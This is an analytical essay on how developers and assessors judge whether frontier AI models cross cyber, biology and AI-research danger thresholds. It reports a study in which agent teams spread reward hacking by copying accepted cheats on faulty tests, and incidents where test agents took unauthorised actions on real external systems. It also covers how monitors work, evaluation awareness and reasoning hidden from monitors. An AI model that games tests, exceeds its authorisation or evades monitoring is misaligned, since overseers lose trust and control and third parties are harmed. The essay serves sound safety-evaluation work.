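With cheap subagents, the team scores 72, but the score drops by 21 points if the cheap model also replaces the tested model as lead. The tested model is therefore essential to the result, and an attacker could use the same subagents, so the 72 should count and the model crosses the threshold. The 83 is much weaker evidence of what the tested model can do, because the other company's model scores 82 without it.

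The bootstrapping budget must cover the cost of hired subagents. If a subagent is available only through another company's interface, the assessor should leave that company's filters on, because an attacker would face them too. The filters may block less than expected, since a request for one piece of an attack can look harmless by itself. The assessor should also record the version of every subagent and repeat the test when a much better subagent becomes available.

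### How cheating spreads through a team

A team of agents can get a high score by spreading one member's shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, typically by making the program return the wrong answer the test expected.

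Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their work. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Adding agents also raises the chance that at least one will start cheating. If 16 agents each had the lone agent's 7% chance of cheating and acted independently, at least one would cheat 69% of the time. In the actual teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced most of the increase over 7% to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

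Having another agent check the work only partly protected against cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheats that agents copy from one another make the team's score too high if the assessor's grader has the same flaw as the visible test. If the grader rejects the cheats, the score may be too low, because some of those agents could have solved the problem honestly. Agents that read the same record also don't make independent attempts, so 50 agents may amount to far fewer than 50 independent tries.

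The size of the problem depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may be very different in other work.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. When an assessor wants independent attempts, the agents should share no record. A team needs a shared record, but the assessor can clear it and start new instances before each task. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

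## From test results to a verdict

After testing scaffolds, self-training and subagents, an assessor has the model's best score for each budget. If the model scored above the threshold on a budget that an attacker could match, the assessor can conclude that it crosses the threshold. If all the scores are below the threshold, the assessor still has to judge what the model might have done with methods that nobody tried.

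Successes are stronger evidence than failures. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and its score supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set. A failure may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. A model that fails all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of 22%, since a model with that rate would fail 12 times in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

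### How scores became decisions in 2026

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, the model can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

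In August, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI announced that the early results were too strong to rule out a Critical rating. It had concluded on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level, so it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It confirmed the Critical rating in September.

An outside test gave a less clear result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Its score for avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

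Both of OpenAI's criteria involve hardened targets, so an assessor with only Irregular's results might have kept Astra at High. But experts working with OpenAI had already seen Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI was right to give that success more weight than Astra's failures in Irregular's tests.

Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in biology and decided the other way. Its lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, partly because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)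 for that model, Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

In November, Anthropic reported on a 16-hour exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided the model was below CB-2.

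A verdict based on a model's weaknesses holds only while those weaknesses last, so an assessor who counts bootstrapped ability should ask which ones the model could fix within the budget. Participants in the November exercise also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. A model that can write its own scaffold might solve that problem in an afternoon. Poor judgement about what is new would be harder to fix, because the model has no quick way to find out when it is wrong.

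Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has not made clear how high the numbers would have to go to trigger the threshold.

Sometimes a score reaches the relevant range and the company still doesn't act on it. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, one without safeguards, on planning and running an influence campaign. It scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed to be saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models. Those objections are fair, but Anthropic could have raised them before it ran the model. A company that sets aside a high score afterwards should at least say what evidence would settle the question.

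Other verdicts depend mostly on argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists the chance that this claim is wrong among its limitations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later explained that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The verdict changed because of how models behaved during testing, not because of a score.

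### The UK's network test

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak route for models to find. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute left no such route in Zero Energy and gave it stronger security controls. A security firm helped build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

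| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the testers cut the models off from the internet and switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. The institute plans to test that starting point separately from one outside the network.

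Some of these conditions made the attack easier than a real one, while the lack of internet access made it harder. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the attacker had less to search but also fewer ways to get in.

The test also captured some bootstrapped ability. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the attack, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Each run's cost included this work, so the $168 covers both the tools and the break-in.

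That cost is well within the $1,000 budget for a novice attacker used earlier, which would pay for five typical runs. But a novice using the public model would face its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI reported before the launch. The institute's result is therefore most relevant to protecting the weights and to deciding who gets a version with fewer restrictions. (A thief would also have to run the model on their own or rented hardware, which could cost more or less than $168.)

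Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs had the same target. Even so, the institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a complete attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It also cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

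The next table compares the conditions and verdicts of these assessments.

| Assessment | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, influence campaigns | Helpful-only version; simulated targets | Inconclusive |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2, biology | People working with the model for 16 hours | Below CB-2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Experts set it against a hardened browser and operating system | Critical, "with the right tools and access" |
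| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, avoiding detection | Meaningful risk, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, cybersecurity | No safeguards, internet or human defenders; extra access at the start; median of 15.4 hours and $168 | Supports the Critical rating |

### What a test without the internet can miss

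Several times in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions on other organisations' real systems, as Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Developers responded by restricting what agents could reach. In July, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then began requiring stronger isolation, so that a model that broke through one barrier would not automatically reach the internet or other internal networks. As of August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and testing runs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to the new environment. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal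 evaluations. That month, the AI Security Institute also announced it had changed the security of its tests and still had work to do.

These precautions protect other people's systems, but they also remove much of what a model could use to improve itself. An offline model can't download a better scaffold, find training data, or use another company's model as a subagent. The agents that trained small models in PostTrainBench started with no training data and relied on the internet to find some.

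An assessor who tests offline should be most cautious about a verdict that the model is below the threshold. Zero Energy was offline and the Astra models still got in, so the lack of internet access gives no reason to doubt that result. If they had failed, nobody could have told whether they lacked the skill or just a tool that anyone can download.

Some of the missing resources are easy to supply. A dated copy of public sources can include software packages, training data and public scaffolds as well as documents. The assessor can also run a few open models inside the isolated network and let the tested model use them as subagents. But these resources include only what the assessor thinks to provide, and a model that could search freely might find something better.

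The assessor can use harmless tasks to estimate how much live internet access would add to the model's score. The model tries a set of ordinary programming problems with the offline copy and then a similar set with live access under close supervision. If it scores 5 points higher online, the assessor can add about 5 points to its score on the dangerous tasks. The estimate is rough, since live access may help more with one kind of task than the other.

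Supervision can't make live access completely safe. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. That is fast enough to interrupt a five-hour attack, but an agent can submit a form to a real website in seconds. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. An assessor should leave this extra computing out of the bootstrapping budget, because an attacker would not run the monitoring.

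### Removing refusals and adding skill

Critics have long complained that companies rarely fine-tune a model for the specific dangerous task they are testing, but testers now routinely remove or switch off safeguards. Anthropic uses helpful-only versions for some tests, and it gives outside testers models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both. The UK test of Astra also used a version without cyber safeguards.

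But a model doesn't get better at writing attacks just because it stops refusing to write them. To find out how good it could become, the assessor would have to train it on many practice attacks. OpenAI did this kind of work in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. It trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested those versions.

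The criticism still applies to closed models. OpenAI's framework calls for such fine-tuning when the company plans to release the weights, but a thief could also fine-tune a stolen copy. If an assessor cannot afford a full training run, a smaller one would at least show whether the score rises with training. If the assessor does neither, the margin has to allow for what fine-tuning could add.

### Allowing for gains that nobody tested

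#### A fixed margin

The simplest approach is a fixed margin, such as the 6 points in the earlier example with three budgets. The company should set the margin before testing, as with the budget.

The difficulty is choosing the size. The compute-equivalent gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey from 2023 suggest one method. Suppose that a model's score rises by k points whenever its training compute grows tenfold. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of G is then worth

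k × log₁₀(G) points

If k is 10, a gain of 5 is worth about 7 points and a gain of 20 about 13. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, so on these assumptions a margin of 6 points would not cover most of them, even individually. The gains from two independent enhancements would multiply, so gains of 5 and 4 would give a combined gain of 20. In practice, enhancements may overlap. For example, a better prompt and a tool for checking answers might correct the same mistakes.

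Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since built some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into the models. An assessor who added the full gain to a current model's results would count the effect of those techniques twice.

The newer experiments mostly measure gains in points, and the results vary too much to give a single replacement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, rewriting scaffolds produced no average gain on unseen command-line tasks but gains of up to 34 points on unfamiliar games. A margin based on the command-line result would be far too small for tasks like the games.

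It is usually better to take the margin from the model under test. If doubling the budget from $1,000 to $2,000 raises its score by 4 points, those 4 points are a reasonable allowance for a fall in prices or a modest improvement in methods before the next assessment, but not for a breakthrough. The assessor should then add the estimate for missing internet access and an allowance for measurement error.

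Companies can also build a margin into their safeguards. Anthropic set the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 to block some harmless and borderline requests because it wanted more room for error while it improved the filters. It did something similar with Opus 5.5. The margin helps if the assessment underestimated what the public model could do for an attacker, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

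#### A forecast

A forecast can account for gains that have not happened yet. Anthropic once informally estimated a 30% chance that three more months of elicitation work would take a model past some of its warning lines. This is more informative than saying only that the model had not crossed them. But Anthropic had not set a probability that would count as crossing, so the estimate did not commit it to anything. More recently, Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise.

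The 30% estimate is incomplete without the three-month period it covers. If the chance were the same in every further three months, the model would have a 51% chance of crossing a line within six months (1 − 0.7²) and a 66% chance within nine, though new techniques may not arrive so evenly.

A company can work out a trigger in advance by comparing costs. Let C be the cost of strengthening safeguards and L the average harm that those safeguards would prevent if the model really were dangerous. Strengthening them is worthwhile when the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies

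p × L > C, or p > C/L

If L is 20 times C, the company should act once p passes 5%. Nobody can estimate L precisely for a rare catastrophe, but the formula shows why a company should not wait until danger is more likely than not.

The forecaster can't use Anthropic's 30% directly in this formula, because the company set its warning lines below the level at which it thought a model would be dangerous. A model could cross a line and still be safe, so the forecaster needs a separate probability for the threshold itself.

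#### A date for re-testing

The assessor can also give a verdict an expiry date, as long as the developer will still be able to restrict the model then. Suppose the model is 9 points below the threshold after the assessor has allowed for measurement error, and better scaffolds have been adding about 2 points a month. At that rate it would reach the threshold in four and a half months, so re-testing after three months would leave some time to act.

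A verdict's period of validity should start when testing ends, not when the report is published. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report came out on August 14 but covered developments only up to July 15. A three-month verdict based on it would have expired in mid-October.

Re-testing also requires a test that is still hard enough. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time it was used. A later model can't improve on succeeding every time, though it may succeed faster or more cheaply. Some of Anthropic's best tests of automated research have also saturated. If a company promises to re-test in three months, somebody has to start building a harder test now.

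The date, the margin and the forecast can be used together. The margin covers gains made before the next test, and the forecast helps evaluators decide how large the margin should be and how long they can safely wait to test again.

### A model verdict

In this invented example, a company tests a model on 100 tasks that involve breaking into simulated networks, and the threshold is 70. The model scores 56 with $1,000 and 60 with $2,000, so the company allows 4 points for lower prices and better methods. Results on harmless tasks suggest that live internet access would add another 5 points, and repeated tests suggest allowing 3 for measurement error. The total margin is 12. Adding all three in full is fairly cautious, since the model may not gain from every one.

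The company might publish a verdict like this:

> On December 5, 2026, Model A is below the company's cyberattack threshold of 70 for an attacker with $1,000 and four weeks, but above it for an attacker with $1 million and six months. On the $1,000 budget, at December 2026 prices, the model scored 56. It started with the best public scaffold and without its safety training. It could rewrite the scaffold, fine-tune a copy of itself and use subagents, with no limit on tokens except their cost. It had a copy of public sources dated November 1, but no live internet access or expert help. A 12-point margin for measurement error (3), lower prices and better methods (4) and the missing internet access (5) brings the total to 68. On the $1 million budget, the model scored 78 before any margin. The company will therefore apply its stricter security to the weights immediately. It will allow public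 access through a monitored interface until March 5, 2027, and will test the model again before then. It will test sooner if a new scaffold or training method raises the model's score by more than 4 points.

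## Alternatives: a threshold for AI research or a limit on the base model

The verdict on Model A took a lot of testing and covered only cyberattacks. The company would have to repeat most of that work for biology, and again for its next model. Developers could try to avoid this repetition in two ways. They could set one threshold for skill at AI research and stop estimating what the model might build in other fields. Or they could limit how strong the base model may become, on the theory that every later improvement depends on the base model.

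### Three definitions of an AI research threshold

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic reasons that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. It also thinks skill at AI research is easier to assess than skill in other fields. OpenAI and Google have similar thresholds, but the three companies measure different things.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
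|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google, September 2025 | People have used the model to develop AI, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost |
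| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research |

OpenAI's lower level should come first, because it requires only a good assistant, with researchers still in charge. Anthropic also had an early level in version 2.1, which a model crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. Version 3.4 has no equivalent, although Anthropic thinks it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

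### Anthropic's doubling test

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold without replacing anyone if AI progress speeds up enough. Anthropic counts the rate as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. If compute normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means 81-fold growth in one year. For a baseline of g-fold annual growth, the threshold is g²-fold growth in a year.

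Version 2.1 also required two years of progress in one, measured against the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at 35-fold a year, so the test required roughly 1,000-fold growth. Under version 3.4, the new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, so a company that only bought twice as many chips would not meet the test. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

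Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

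Even with good data, analysts can disagree about whether the rate has doubled. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of the company's estimates for the period up to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, progress sped up by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, which is just short of a doubling. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, progress sped up by a factor of 4.28, far more than a doubling.

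The cause is even harder to establish. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models drove that change, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

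Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives AI more of the credit and thinks its labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. A shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow progress later. An assessor who agrees with Davidson could conclude that the threshold is close or already crossed, while one who agrees with nostalgebraist could find no evidence of automated research in the same curve.

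### What automated research can do now

Direct tests of research ability avoid some of this argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that the company repeats for each new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

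In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

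Staff surveys support the same conclusion, though less reliably. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February Risk Report, recommends larger samples and more detailed answer choices for the company's surveys. It also raises the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

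Models have been weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, and asked several models what they would have done. An AI judge that could see how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Selecting only moments when the researcher chose badly favors the models, but the rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview suggests that models are improving at this.

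### A threshold the size of a laboratory

People set the goal in all these experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals, and a model could not replace a whole research staff without that ability.

Bootstrapping requires much less of it. An attacker who asks a model to get better at breaking into networks has already chosen the goal, and the model can test whether each change helped on a practice network. The remaining work is mostly a loop of editing, running and measuring, the kind of work Mythos Preview did so well in the speed test. A model far below the AI research threshold may therefore still be able to bootstrap itself past a cyberattack threshold.

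The model in the calendar-app example gained 13 points in a day, and GLM-5.2 raised its own score by about 10 points by rewriting its scaffold. Neither had to do anything like the work of a research laboratory. Agents that fine-tune small models have also improved them without that kind of work. If a model is only 10 points below a biology or cyberattack threshold, a gain of that size is enough to reach it, but may be far too small to show up in the overall pace of AI progress.

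Crossing the AI research threshold doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the other thresholds either. A model could be very good at improving software and still have to wait a week for each result from a biology lab. Its developer would have good reason to protect the weights, but someone would still need to test how much the model could help with a biological weapon.

The AI research threshold does work well for a model that can build its own successor. Bootstrapping tests work poorly for such a model because its possible gains have no natural stopping point, and a test with a small budget may miss the danger completely. Safeguards for automated AI research also cover harms that no biology or cyber score measures. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even its chief executive could not easily bypass the limits on internal use.

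Anthropic's 2023 policy came closer to combining the two approaches. In it, the company tentatively suggested that a level above ASL-3 include a model whose weights would greatly boost a malicious AI programme, for instance by making it much more likely to reach other dangerous abilities within a given time. That is close to a bootstrapping budget, since it specifies an attacker, a time limit and a threshold in another field. The current definition concerns Anthropic's own staff and the general pace of progress, so an assessor has to work out separately how much the same skill would help an attacker.

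An early research threshold of the kind Anthropic considers adding could help here. An assessor might give each model $1,000 and a set of harmless tasks, then measure how much it could raise its own score on unseen tasks. If it gained a point or two, a modest margin might be enough in biology and cybersecurity. If it gained ten points, the assessor would run the full bootstrapping tests in both fields. The harmless tasks would need to give about as much feedback as the dangerous ones, or the result could be misleading.

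### A limit on pretraining loss

The other alternative leaves research skill aside and starts with the base model. A base model learns by predicting text one token at a time, and its pretraining loss is its average error:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same measure as e^L when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 0.99 then means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means that it was about 47%.

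Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers coordinate using a base model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. He argues that later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

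Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, which proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

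If Pachocki is right about where ability comes from, a limit on the base model might seem to make bootstrapping tests unnecessary, because capping the base model's strength would cap everything that anyone, including the model itself, could build from it. In the notation used earlier, S*(m,B) would have a known ceiling even with a very large budget.

#### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's own models show how high that ceiling can be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures:

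| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

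Kaplan had a reason to look for weaknesses in a rival's proposal, but Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in those years came after pretraining.

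The 22 points came from OpenAI's engineers rather than from bootstrapping, and the engineers had far more money than a novice attacker has, so the points don't show what GPT-4o could have done for itself with $1,000. But they show that two base models of about equal strength can lead to very different systems. Writing a scaffold, delegating to subagents or fine-tuning a copy doesn't change the base model's loss, because developers measure it before any of that work begins. A limit on loss would therefore miss every route to bootstrapped ability except a model helping to pretrain its successor.

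#### A faster fall in 2026

Pretraining matters more now than it did when OpenAI built o3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out its newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The newest model, from November, had a loss of 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old one.

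The recent pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That would cause a sharp fall even without automated research, and the fall would slow once OpenAI caught up.

The capabilities index has not sped up to match. METR has since suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is only a hypothesis, but it would matter for bootstrapping, because two models with the same loss could score alike in a short test and differently when each could use many more tokens.

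#### Comparing and gaming the number

Companies also can't compare their losses directly. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, yet they scored 179.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's index. Each company uses its own code as the test text, and Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

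Deliberate distortion is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but others are less obvious. Kaplan lists changes to the last stage of pretraining and to the training objective that could worsen the loss while leaving the finished product just as good. A company that wants to stay under the limit would give up almost nothing by making these changes, because customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a finished model's score on a capabilities index, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

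Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep discovering better ways to pretrain models, without using them, while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly. They think further post-training could plausibly turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, because it would slow development and developers could add other limits later.

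Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It would miss later gains and be easy to distort, but he is more concerned that it would give companies a reason to do much more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. He thinks this may be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Among four Claude models that Anthropic trained at about the same time, the rating for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, since Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. He acknowledges a danger in stronger base models, which can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors could read it.

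If companies did respond to a limit in this way, assessors would have more reason to test bootstrapped ability. Scaffolds, fine-tuning and subagents would be among the main ways left to improve a model, and developers would presumably use their models for much of the work.

#### Loss as an early warning

Loss is more useful for deciding when to test. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model still lacks most of the skills that a dangerous-capability assessment tests for. Loss also reflects improvements in method that a count of computing operations misses. California's SB 53 begins to apply at 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, including models that advanced the frontier. A sharp fall in loss could prompt a new assessment even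 when the training run was too small to attract a regulator's attention.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss for this purpose and also tracking the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would be able to test models before release. He also connects these measures to a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to wait some days between the end of a frontier model's training and its first use in AI capabilities research. A few days would be enough for a one-day bootstrapping test, but not for the four weeks in the novice attacker's budget.
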